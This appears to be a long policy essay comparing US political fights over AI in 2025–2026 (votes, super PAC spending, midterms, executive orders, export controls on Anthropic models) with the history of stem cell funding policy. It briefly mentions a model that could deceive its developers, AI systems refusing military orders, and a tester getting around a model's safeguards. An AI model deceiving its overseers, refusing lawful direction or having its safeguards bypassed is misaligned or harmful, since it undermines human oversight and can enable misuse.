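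The following month Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI models, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). He was responding to a security incident that involved OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. Subramanyam wanted to strengthen a bill from the other party, whereas the stem cell campaigners of 2004 wanted to make the difference between the parties as visible as possible.

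None of this became law before the midterms. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Some House Democrats then asked Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, to delay the recess until the House passed AI safeguards (CBS News, 2026, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). Their argument was partisan, but it blamed Republicans for inaction, which is easier than agreeing on what to do.

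### What the votes show

The votes that Congress has held on AI do not fall into one pattern.

| Date | Vote | Result | Party pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | House passes the Take It Down Act, against intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes | 409–2 | None |
| July 2025 | Senate strikes a ten-year block on most state AI laws | 99–1 | None |
| September 2026 | Senate tries to advance a bill on data centers' electricity costs | 57–43, short of the 60 needed | Democrats block it |
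| November 2026 | Senate advances a broad energy bill with a data center provision | 73–25 | At least 21 of the 25 opponents are Democrats |

The Senate's 99–1 vote against blocking state AI laws is the clearest test of whether the parties split over who should regulate AI, and they did not. House Republicans had proposed the block, but Mathur wrote that so many people had condemned it by then that Republican senators seemed to have no choice. The vote does not show that the parties agree on what the rules should be, because both could have rejected this plan simply because they distrusted it.

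The Senate came closest to a party-line vote on September 30, 2026, on a bill that would have pressed state regulators to keep data centers from raising other customers' energy bills. It fell short with 57 votes to advance it, according to Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate* (2026). Republicans held 53 seats, so few Democrats can have joined them. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) called the House-passed bill bipartisan. Senate Democrats argued that it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* (2026). Some dismissed it as campaign messaging, according to National Journal's *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain* (2026).

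On the Ratepayer Protection Act, both parties told voters they wanted to protect them from data centers, and each tried to look tougher than the other. Voters could easily tell the parties apart in the stem cell dispute because a vote was either for or against funding.

The November vote is weaker evidence. Several senators who opposed the bill, including Van Hollen and Booker, support making data centers pay, although the headline of Greenwood (2026), *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*, which lists the opponents, makes them sound friendly to the industry. The bill would also speed up federal approval of large energy projects, which gives environmentally minded Democrats another reason to oppose it. At least 20 Democrats and independents voted to advance it.

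### The AI super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle. Most of the money came from two rival networks, described in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
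|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna ($25 million) | Anthropic, among others |
| Wants | Light regulation and one national standard | Stronger safeguards |
| Arm for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Arm for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

Each network backs candidates in both parties, and in some races they took the opposite sides from those a voter might expect. In Florida's 25th district, the safety network's Republican arm spent about $857,000 on the Republican, Scott Singer, while the industry network's Democratic arm spent about $260,000 on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz. Public First also supported Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska whom Roe had classed as worried only about China.

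Overall, though, each side's spending favoured one party. Rouhandeh found that by late October pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, while sceptical groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats. These totals appear to leave out candidates who lost their primaries, and the largest fight was in a primary.

In the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's law on frontier AI, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher. But Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, noted that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's money helped one critic defeat another.

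Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, reported that the two networks had spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races on television and digital advertisements. The advertisements largely avoided AI, so voters did not learn from them where the parties stood on it. The industry network also became less active after the primaries. By late October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, described AI super PACs changing tactics because voters in both parties disliked the technology.

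### AI in the November 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of Congress on November 3. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Time's Chow (2026) credits anger over data centers with helping some of them. The best example is the Senate race in South Carolina, a strongly Republican state. Two super PACs spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican appointed to her late brother Lindsey's seat, who said in an August debate, "We need to build data centers." Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", built a website under that name and won 51.1% to 46.7%.

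Andrews used data centers as a wedge issue, since most Republicans in YouGov's polling also opposed having one nearby. But she campaigned on the cost of living, health care and the war as well, and 2026 was a good year for Democrats almost everywhere. In Sataua's list of close races, most Republicans lost whether the industry network or the safety network had backed them, so being Republican probably hurt them more than their position on AI.

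Ballot measures let people vote on data centers separately from candidates. On the same night, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 such measures, Stan reported. People in places that vote for different parties evidently agreed, so the issue is useful in a campaign against a Republican who supports data centers but is poorly suited to dividing voters by party.

The side with crypto and AI money lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the midterms, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. Commentators also cite this result, but it is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because $170 million of the $250 million came from crypto, according to her later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). The most expensive defeat was in Ohio, where the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from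 returning to the Senate and he beat the Republican Jon Husted anyway.

A few groups and candidates tried to make AI itself an issue. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, called AI the most important issue of the election and wanted a ban on superintelligence. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, attacked Republicans' records on AI in Michigan, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania. The Guardrails Alliance, which wants regulation, ran advertisements against members of both parties. These campaigns covered only a few states, and neither party ran on AI nationally.

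### Whether either party has done what Democrats did in 2004

The parties have not split over catastrophic risk, because Democrats have not agreed on a position opposing the president's. Curi wrote on election day that AI was becoming a wedge issue, but the candidates using it that way mostly talked about electricity, jobs and the influence of rich donors.

On data centers, Democrats have a popular position, an opponent in the White House and one striking victory in a Republican state. But they don't have the position to themselves, because Republican candidates such as Rogers took it up within months. Some Republican leaders also supported stem cell research in 2004, but President Bush was running against it, and Republican Senate candidates could not change what voters heard from him. No presidential candidate was on the ballot in 2026 to have that effect.

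The splits inside the parties may last, partly because AI policy involves many decisions, while the stem cell funding fight came down to whether to pay for research that destroyed new embryos. A Republican can back the industry on permits and oppose it on children's chatbots, and a Democrat who wants a data center moratorium may still want to beat China. At a private gathering described in an article that Min's House office posted, Republicans worried about fake pornography and about AI systems refusing military orders, while Democrats raised government data, energy use and the war with Iran. Some donors have paid politicians in both parties to stay friendly to the industry, and others have done the same to keep them wary of it.

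The stem cell record weakens part of this argument. Republicans were divided in 2004 and for years afterward, yet a wide party gap opened because Democrats united behind their nominee. Hawley's dissent therefore would not prevent a party gap on AI. The split among Democrats matters more, and parties usually settle such splits in a presidential primary. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, suggested to Axios that the possible candidates were waiting for the midterm results before taking clearer positions.

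Democratic leaders in Congress could give voters a cue sooner. Van Hollen, who was challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats in November, has said that "frontier AI models pose risks for all of humanity today", and Amram gave him a higher grade than Schumer for taking the danger seriously. If he became majority leader, Democratic voters would hear more about catastrophic risk from their party's leadership. Control of Congress would also give Democrats a reason to compromise, since they would need Trump's signature. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, which would mean working with Republicans like Obernolte.

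Republicans could also move first. Carlson asked Axios what would happen if Vice President JD Vance became the first major presidential candidate, other than Ocasio-Cortez, to support a data center moratorium. Democrats who followed him would look late, and both parties would oppose data centers. Vance would have taken the issue that worked for Andrews away from the Democrats, without having to address whether AI could end humanity.

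## Presidential decisions on stem cell funding, and why they kept changing

Presidential candidates taught voters where the parties stood on embryonic stem cell research, and presidents made most of the policy. Between 1999 and 2026, four administrations changed the rules on federal funding for the research, each without a new law. Most of the resulting policies were executive compromises that a successor could undo, and all of them had to comply with the same short condition in the yearly health spending bill.

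### What the rider left open

That condition is the Dickey Amendment, a 1995 rider that lawyers usually call Dickey-Wicker after its sponsors, House Republicans Jay Dickey and Roger Wicker. It bars the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the NIH, from funding the creation of human embryos for research, or any research in which embryos are destroyed, discarded or knowingly put at more risk than the rules allow for a fetus in the womb. President Clinton signed it, although his administration had been willing to fund work on embryos left over from fertility treatment. According to The New Atlantis' *Stem Cell Research Funding*, Congress has made only one important change to the wording, extending it to cloned embryos in 1997, presumably because of Dolly the sheep.

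Congress wrote the rider before anyone had grown human embryonic stem cells. After scientists grew them in 1998, the NIH needed to know whether it could fund research on cells that someone else had already taken from an embryo. In January 1999 Harriet Rabb, the chief lawyer at HHS, advised that it could. She reasoned that the rider protects embryos, and that a line of stem cells is not an embryo as the law defines one.

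In 2000 the NIH issued guidelines based on legal advice from Harriet Rabb, general counsel of the Department of Health and Human Services. Private money would pay for extracting the cells, and federal money could then pay for studying them. Opponents thought this distinction was empty, since a laboratory could destroy an embryo one week and apply for a grant to study its cells the next. Clinton left office before the NIH had made any grants under the guidelines.

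### Bush's cutoff date

George W. Bush ordered a review early in 2001 and announced his own policy on television on August 9. It allowed the NIH to fund research on cell lines that already existed, but not on any made later.

Bush reasoned that the embryos used to create the existing lines were already dead, so studying their cells would not require destroying more. Funding research on future lines, however, would give laboratories a reason to destroy more embryos. A cutoff date removed that reason because new lines would not qualify for funding. Bush therefore accepted Rabb's distinction between making cells and using them, but added the cutoff.

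How much research the policy allowed depended on how many lines were available. Bush said more than 60 existed, and the NIH later listed 78 as eligible. But some had failed to grow, and others belonged to foreign laboratories that did not share them. An essay in The New Atlantis, written during Donald Trump's first term and sympathetic to Bush, put the number scientists could use at 21.

Even so, the policy was not a ban, since the NIH spent $294 million on embryonic stem cell research under it, including grants for more than 250 projects in 2008, according to The New Atlantis. But John Kerry used the word "ban" four times in one short radio address in 2004. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan defended the word, calling the policy "a ban dressed up as a compromise" in 2011.

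The compromise became harder to defend as the science advanced, because no new lines could be added to the list. Laboratories had grown the early lines with mouse cells, which made doctors wary of putting those lines into patients. Researchers also wanted new lines that carried the mutations behind particular diseases.

Bush's defenders replied that American scientists still led the field. The New Atlantis reports that they produced at least 40% of the world's publications on human embryonic stem cells every year from 2000. A 2006 analysis found that 85% of published studies worldwide had used lines that qualified for American funding. That could mean the eligible lines were good enough, or that most scientists used the lines they could get and find funding for.

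### Two bills and two vetoes

Members of Congress tried to overturn the cutoff date by law. A group of 206 House members, including many moderate Republicans, wrote to Bush in 2004 asking him to widen funding. The next year Mike Castle, a Delaware Republican, introduced the Stem Cell Research Enhancement Act. It would have let the NIH fund research on stem cell lines regardless of when they were created, as long as the embryos came from fertility clinics and would otherwise have been discarded. The bill left the Dickey-Wicker rider in place, so federal money still could not have paid for destroying embryos.

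The House passed the bill in May 2005. The Senate passed it more than a year later, even though its Republican leader, Bill Frist, had endorsed looser limits in July 2005. In the table, independents who sat with the Democrats count as Democrats.

| Vote | Total | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| House passes the first bill, May 2005 | 238–194 | 188–14 | 50–180 |
| Senate passes the first bill, July 2006 | 63–37 | 44–1 | 19–36 |
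| House tries to override the veto, July 2006 | 235–193 | 184–14 | 51–179 |
| Senate passes the second bill, April 2007 | 63–34 | 46–2 | 17–32 |
| House passes the second bill, June 2007 | 247–176 | 210–16 | 37–160 |

In May 2005, 93% of the House Democrats who voted backed the bill, compared with 22% of the Republicans. The gap between the parties' voters was much smaller, at 25 points in Gallup's poll that month.

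A Republican Congress sent Bush the first bill, and he vetoed it on July 19, 2006, the day after the Senate passed it. It was his first veto in more than five years as president. The House tried to override the veto the same day but fell 51 votes short of the required two-thirds.

Democrats won control of Congress that November and passed a nearly identical bill in 2007. It received 63 votes in the Senate, two short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, and fell 35 short in the House. Bush vetoed the bill in June, and Democratic leaders did not attempt an override. That year he also directed the NIH to pursue ways of getting similar cells without destroying embryos.

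The veto protected Bush's policy long after it had lost majority support. A president needs only a little more than a third of one chamber to sustain a veto, and Bush had 193 votes in the House when about 143 would have been enough. Many Republican voters opposed a second veto, but their opposition made no practical difference.

### Obama's order and the lawsuit against it

On March 9, 2009, less than two months after taking office, Barack Obama signed an executive order that removed the cutoff date. It let the NIH support any "responsible, scientifically worthy" stem cell research that the law allowed, and left the agency to write the details.

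The NIH's July 2009 guidelines were themselves a compromise. Scientists could use federal money to study lines from embryos that fertility patients had created to have children, no longer needed, and donated with informed consent. They could not use it to study lines from embryos created for research or by cloning. The rider still barred them from using federal money to extract the cells. According to Drug Discovery News' *Embryonic stem cell research*, the NIH approved the first 13 lines in December 2009.

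Opponents sued Obama's health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, that August. In *Sherley v. Sebelius*, adult stem cell researchers James Sherley and Theresa Deisher argued that the guidelines broke the Dickey-Wicker rider. The case took more than three years.

1. In October 2009 Judge Royce Lamberth dismissed it, ruling that none of the plaintiffs had standing, meaning a personal injury that a court could remedy.
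2. In June 2010 an appeals court revived it for the two scientists. They competed with embryonic stem cell researchers for NIH grants, so a policy that brought in more competitors could harm them.
3. On August 23, 2010, Lamberth ordered the NIH to stop funding the research while the case went on. Studying the cells depended on destroying embryos, he reasoned, so the two were parts of the same research.
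4. On September 9 the appeals court suspended his order, and the NIH resumed funding.
5. In April 2011 the appeals court ruled 2–1 that the rider was "ambiguous" and that the NIH had "reasonably concluded" that it could fund work on existing cells.
6. Lamberth then ruled for the government in July 2011. The appeals court upheld that result in 2012, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2013.

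Lamberth's August 2010 order could have undone more than Obama's policy. If studying the cells counted as research in which embryos are destroyed, then Bush's policy had been illegal too, because scientists had destroyed embryos to make the cell lines he made eligible for funding. The same reasoning would have applied to every president's compromise since 1999.

The majority in 2011 relied partly on the rider's use of the present tense. The rider covers research in which embryos "are destroyed", and the majority reasoned that a scientist who buys cells from an existing line destroys no embryos. The judges also noted that Congress had kept renewing the rider knowing that the NIH was funding such work. The plaintiffs' supporters answered that Congress had meant to keep federal money out of the whole process, including the steps after an embryo's death.

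The government won because the appeals court found the NIH's reading of the rider reasonable, though the court did not say it was the only possible one. Under *Chevron* deference, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so the court did not have to settle what the rider meant. The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in 2024 but left earlier rulings in place.

### Fetal tissue, a separate but linked fight

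Scientists also use fetal tissue from abortions, for example to study development. The Dickey-Wicker rider covers embryos, so it does not determine whether the NIH can fund this work. But many opponents of embryonic stem cell research object to fetal tissue research for similar reasons, and presidents have changed the policy on it even more often. Ropes & Gray's *NIH Prohibits Use of Federal Funds for Research Involving Human Fetal Tissue* (2026) traces the changes.

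In 1988 the Reagan administration stopped federal funding for research on transplanting fetal tissue. Clinton lifted the moratorium in January 1993, and later that year Congress wrote the funding into law, with rules on consent and a ban on selling the tissue. George W. Bush limited embryonic stem cell funding but did not bring the moratorium back.

In June 2019 the first Trump administration ended the government's own research with tissue from induced abortions and required an ethics board to review outside scientists' proposals for such research. In 2020 the board recommended against funding 13 of the 14 proposals it reviewed. The Biden administration dropped the board in April 2021 and returned to the pre-2019 grant process, as Heidt reported in *NIH Reverses Limits on Human Fetal Tissue Research*.

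Lifting the limits did not return fetal tissue research to its old level. The NIH spent $115 million on it in 2018 and $53 million in 2024, according to HealthDay's *NIH Ends Funding for Research Using Human Fetal Tissue*. Better alternatives may account for some of the drop. Scientists may also have been reluctant to build careers on funding that the next president could take away.

### What the government has done since January 2025

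The second Trump administration went further than the first on fetal tissue. At his confirmation hearings, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. promised to restore the earlier policy. The administration then moved to let 17 NIH grants worth $22 million expire, and on January 22, 2026, the NIH stopped funding research that uses tissue from elective abortions. Researchers may still use tissue from miscarriages and stillbirths, but scientists who use fetal tissue say such tissue is often unsuitable for study.

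In *NIH Announces Shift Away from Human Fetal Tissue Research*, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya (2026) justified the agency's ban on the grounds that it had supported only 77 such projects in 2024 and that newer methods could replace them. The next day HHS (2026) extended the ban to the rest of the department and added a moral reason, to "uphold the sanctity of human life".

In October the Pentagon adopted the same ban for military research in a memorandum. *Trump Admin Bans Using Aborted Baby Parts in War Department Research* (Ertelt, 2026), an article on an anti-abortion news site, reports that the memorandum took effect at once and expires on October 20, 2028, three months before the next president takes office.

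The change on embryonic stem cells has been smaller. On January 23, 2026, the NIH (2026) paused approval of new cell lines and asked the public whether other cells could replace embryonic ones. Scientists can still use federal money to study the 503 lines already approved, more than 200 of which carry mutations linked to disease. The agency said laboratories were submitting fewer lines and it had approved the most recent one in December 2023.

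HHS officials made their own preference clearer. Deputy Secretary Jim O'Neill said in the NIH announcement, "The American people deserve better alternatives to human embryonic stem cells."

Both sides of the old dispute responded as they had before. The main international society of stem cell scientists, ISSCR (2026), called the cells "essential and irreplaceable" and asked the agency to lift the pause. Louttit (2026), in *Public Comment*, welcomed the review on behalf of the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group. In June 2026, the NIH registry page showed that the pause was still in force.

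The pause works much like Bush's cutoff date, since scientists can use federal money for the lines already on a list but cannot add to it. It affects them much less, because the list has 503 lines, compared with 21 under Bush, and they had almost stopped adding to it. Trump did not need to revoke Obama's order to impose the pause. The order lets the health secretary fund the research, which includes the power to stop approving lines, so an NIH notice was enough.

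### Why no compromise lasted

The rider barred the NIH from funding certain research and left the rest to the president. Clinton, Bush and Obama all accepted that federally funded scientists could study cells if someone else had paid to extract them, but disagreed about which cells. The law allowed all three policies, so a new president could change the policy with a speech or a signature. Opponents of a change had to persuade a court that the law required a different policy, and in *Sherley* they failed.

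The people who cared most also had little reason to defend a middle position. Bush's cutoff date did not remove the wrong for those who thought that an embryo had the moral standing of a person. The Catholic bishops objected to his decision in 2001 because the government would be supporting research that relied on killing embryos. They and others objected more strongly to Obama's policy. In 2010, after Lamberth's injunction, a group of conservative scholars and writers, including the Princeton philosopher Robert George, asked Obama "to reverse his ill-conceived policy", according to BioEdge's *Call to rethink stem cell policy*. According to a paper for the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, the government would now be encouraging people to destroy embryos, which Bush had tried to avoid.

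Patient groups and most scientists attacked Bush's policy from the other side. They argued that a cutoff date did not make some leftover clinic embryos different from others, and that the distinction harmed patients. Bush's policy therefore had few organized supporters apart from his administration and its allies, who could not protect it once he left office.

Congress might have settled the question in 2009, when Democrats controlled both chambers and the president would have signed the bill. Diana DeGette, a Colorado Democrat, introduced it again in the House in February, and Tom Harkin of Iowa did so in the Senate. Obama then signed his order. By November the House bill had 113 cosponsors, compared with 217 for the 2007 version, and the Senate bill had 10, compared with 41, and both stayed in committee.

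An executive order was easier to get than a law, and once the president had used one to give supporters most of what they wanted, they had less reason to spend time on a law. If Congress had passed the bill, the NIH would have had a much harder time pausing new lines in 2026.

### The rider itself has lasted

The Dickey-Wicker rider has outlasted every president's stem cell policy, even though it expires each year unless Congress renews it. Majorities of both parties have renewed it, including in 2009, when Democrats also held the White House. In 2026 the NIH was still telling scientists that they could not use its money to extract stem cells from embryos.

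The rider's place in a large spending bill helps explain this. A member of Congress who wanted to remove it would have to start a fight over embryos in a bill that funds the whole health department, while keeping last year's wording requires no fight. The rider also restricted its opponents less than it seemed to, because after Rabb's advice scientists could pay for the extraction with private or state money and use federal grants for everything else. Anti-abortion members kept a clear rule against paying for the destruction of embryos and scientists kept most of the funding, so this was the one compromise that neither side had much reason to reopen.

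### How unstable the policy really was

These changes can make the policy seem less stable than it was. The Obama policy stood for almost 17 years before the pause. It survived a full term under Trump, a Republican who opposed abortion, and The New Atlantis counted 20 stem cell lines that the NIH had approved under him by the time of its essay. Spending on human embryonic stem cells rose from $88 million in 2008 to a planned $266 million in the year of the essay. A scientist who started a laboratory in 2011, after the appeals court's ruling, could have worked on approved lines ever since.

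One way to check is to count what happened each time the White House changed parties.

| New party takes office | Embryonic stem cells | Fetal tissue |
|---|---|---|
| 1993, Clinton | No human cells yet | Moratorium lifted |
| 2001, Bush | Clinton's guidelines replaced | No change |
| 2009, Obama | Bush's cutoff date removed | No change |
| 2017, Trump | No change | Restricted in 2019 |
| 2021, Biden | No change | Restrictions lifted |
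| 2025, Trump | New lines paused in 2026 | Funding ended in 2026 |

When the White House changed parties, the new president changed the policy in seven of 11 cases, counting stem cells and fetal tissue separately and treating the 2026 pause as a change. For stem cells alone it was three of five, including the pause, which is mild. A new party in the White House therefore made a change likely but not certain. Since 2017, fetal tissue policy has been less stable than stem cell policy.

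Stem cell policy was stable in the years when politicians had mostly stopped fighting about it. After 2007, scientists could use adult tissue to make cells similar to embryonic stem cells, and by the time of the New Atlantis essay the NIH was spending about 50% more on those cells than on embryonic ones. Fewer people needed new embryonic lines, so a president gained less by defending or attacking them. This explanation also fits the fetal tissue record. The first Trump administration left the embryonic policy alone but restricted fetal tissue research, which anti-abortion groups were still campaigning about.

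A second explanation is that the policy was too popular to reverse without political risk. In Gallup's polls, most Americans called the research acceptable, and that share peaked during Trump's first term. Both explanations are plausible, but they are hard to separate because the alternatives and public support grew in the same years. Neither relies on legal protection, and the policy had very little. A year after Trump's second inauguration, new NIH officials who wanted to move away from embryonic cells stopped new approvals with a notice, without a vote.

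## Presidential decisions on AI, and how long they have lasted

Congress set one fixed limit on stem cell funding, the Dickey-Wicker rider, and presidents changed policy within it. Congress has passed no law governing frontier AI. Since 2023 two presidents have made federal AI policy through orders, plans and, in one case, a letter to a single company.

| Date | Decision | What it required | What happened next |
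|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's order on AI safety | Developers of the largest models to report their safety tests | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| January 2025 | Biden's export rule | A licence to export the most advanced chips and model weights | Trump's Commerce Department declined to enforce it |
| January 2025 | Trump's "Removing Barriers" order | Agencies to undo policies made under Biden's order | In force |
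| December 2025 | Trump's order against state AI laws | Agencies to challenge or penalize states with burdensome rules | In force, but states passed more laws |
| March 2026 | White House policy framework | Nothing binding; it asked Congress to override state rules | Congress had not acted by the midterms |
| March 2026 | Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk | The military to stop buying from Anthropic | Two courts disagreed about it |
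| June 2, 2026 | Trump's order on early access to top models | Agencies to design a voluntary review before release | Officials finished the framework in August and kept it secret |
| June 12, 2026 | Commerce Department letter to Anthropic | A licence before any foreign national could use two models | Commerce lifted the requirement on June 30 |
| September 2026 | Trump's "Super Intelligence" order | Agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" | In force |

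### The change of president in 2025

Biden signed his AI order on October 30, 2023. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial production for national defence, to make companies report on their largest models. Some Republicans argued that Congress had never meant the law for AI. Most of the order was instructions to agencies. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, counts only two main categories of regulation in the order, affecting AI developers and cloud companies.

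Trump repealed Biden's order, as he had promised, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. It had lasted less than 15 months. Three days later he signed an order called "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", and in July he published the AI Action Plan along with further orders, including one meant to keep what he called "woke" AI out of the federal government. The quick reversal resembles the stem cell record, in which Obama removed Bush's cutoff date within two months of taking office.

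One part of Biden's approach survived. The Commerce Department's AI testing center, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examines frontier models before release if companies agree. Anthropic and OpenAI have submitted models since 2024, and many other leading developers joined them later, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. Trump had little reason to abolish testing that the companies accepted, and because it was voluntary, he could continue it without defending a Biden mandate.

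### State laws, and the attempts to block them

With Biden's order gone, no federal rule required the makers of frontier models to address catastrophic risk, and three states wrote their own rules. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describe what those laws require of large developers.

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
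|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |

New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, a small sum for such companies. The laws probably matter more for letting regulators and the public see what a developer promised and whether something went wrong.

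These three were a tiny part of what states were considering. Chris McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, reports more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025. Technology companies complained of a "patchwork" of rules, and Trump took up the complaint in an order he signed on December 11, 2025. According to the law firm DWT (2025), the order was meant to encourage AI development by "preempting or penalizing burdensome state regulation".

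A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, because preemption, meaning federal action that overrides state laws, normally needs a statute or a regulation that a statute authorizes. Trump's order therefore told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold broadband money from some states, and asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress. The White House delayed the order after newspapers reported on a draft and members of Congress, including Republicans, objected. Morrison Foerster (2025) found that the final version limited the proposed legislation in ways the draft had not. Five months before the order, the Senate had voted 99–1 against a block on state AI laws.

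The order did not stop states from passing AI laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month. The following July, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, which includes an audit requirement that goes beyond California's law.

The White House next sought legislation from Congress. Its policy framework of March 2026 proposed overriding state rules and adding some federal protection for children, but opposed creating any new AI regulator, according to Newstex's *What the White House AI content licensing plan means for creators*. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* found much of the administration's framework too vague to tell Congress what steps to take. By the midterms, Congress had not passed the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which also proposed overriding state laws.

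The governors who signed the three state laws are all Democrats, so party seems to affect which states act. But the dispute over preemption follows party lines less closely, because many Republicans want their states to be free to pass AI laws.

### The June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Less than two months later, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed officials to build a system for reviewing the most capable models before release.

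The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up the review in three steps. The National Security Agency (NSA) would run secret tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Finally, the developer and the government would choose those partners together. Trump ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

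Because the tests measure only cyber ability, the review covers a small part of catastrophic AI risk. A model that was poor at hacking but good at deceiving its developers, or at helping someone make a virus, might never qualify for review.

Commentators disagreed about how large a change this was. Cameron (2026) called it drastic in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, and PPC Land compared the review to the one Trump had abolished when he revoked Biden's order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also found some of the new tasks similar to Biden's. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* saw less change, arguing that the White House had briefly considered licensing, dropped the idea, and still had "little appetite to regulate" the industry. On the text alone, CSIS had the better case,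 because Biden had required reports and Trump only invited companies to take part. But the Commerce Department's actions ten days later showed that the text was a poor guide to what the government would do.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it would need a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5, its best public model, or Mythos 5, a more capable one. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

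The two sides disagreed about the cause. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow trick that revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other companies' public models could also find. Outsiders could not check either account because the evidence stayed private.

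The legal basis was also disputed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce relied on a 2018 law that lets it control emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation meant to keep exports from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that most members thought it lacked that power. The letter also covered every foreign person, not only those from hostile countries. Rozenshtein still found the legal theory plausible, at least for outputs that could help someone attack a computer system.

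Commerce first relaxed the controls on June 26, when it let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. On June 30 it dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported. The controls had lasted 18 days, and access to Fable 5 resumed on July 1.

### Licensing in practice

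Also on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, reported that OpenAI complied but did not want such requests to become the long-term default. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Conner concluded that the government was now licensing models in practice. Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, pointed out that the framework Trump had ordered was still unpublished. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether a company that joined could also share its models with foreign governments. In a longer article for the Center for American Progress, Conner argued that no single step amounts to licensing, but that the government now decides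 what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Companies could also see what had happened to Anthropic.

The GPT-5.6 launch is Conner's best evidence, because a company held back a finished product until the government agreed to its release. It is harder to show that this has become a system, because the two known cases happened within a month of each other and nobody outside the process can say whether later models waited for approval. The advocacy group Protect Democracy announced in Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, that it was suing to obtain the framework.

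PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry who had bet on Trump for his hands-off approach now wanted Biden-style regulation back. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the new process was "opaque, almost vibes-based".

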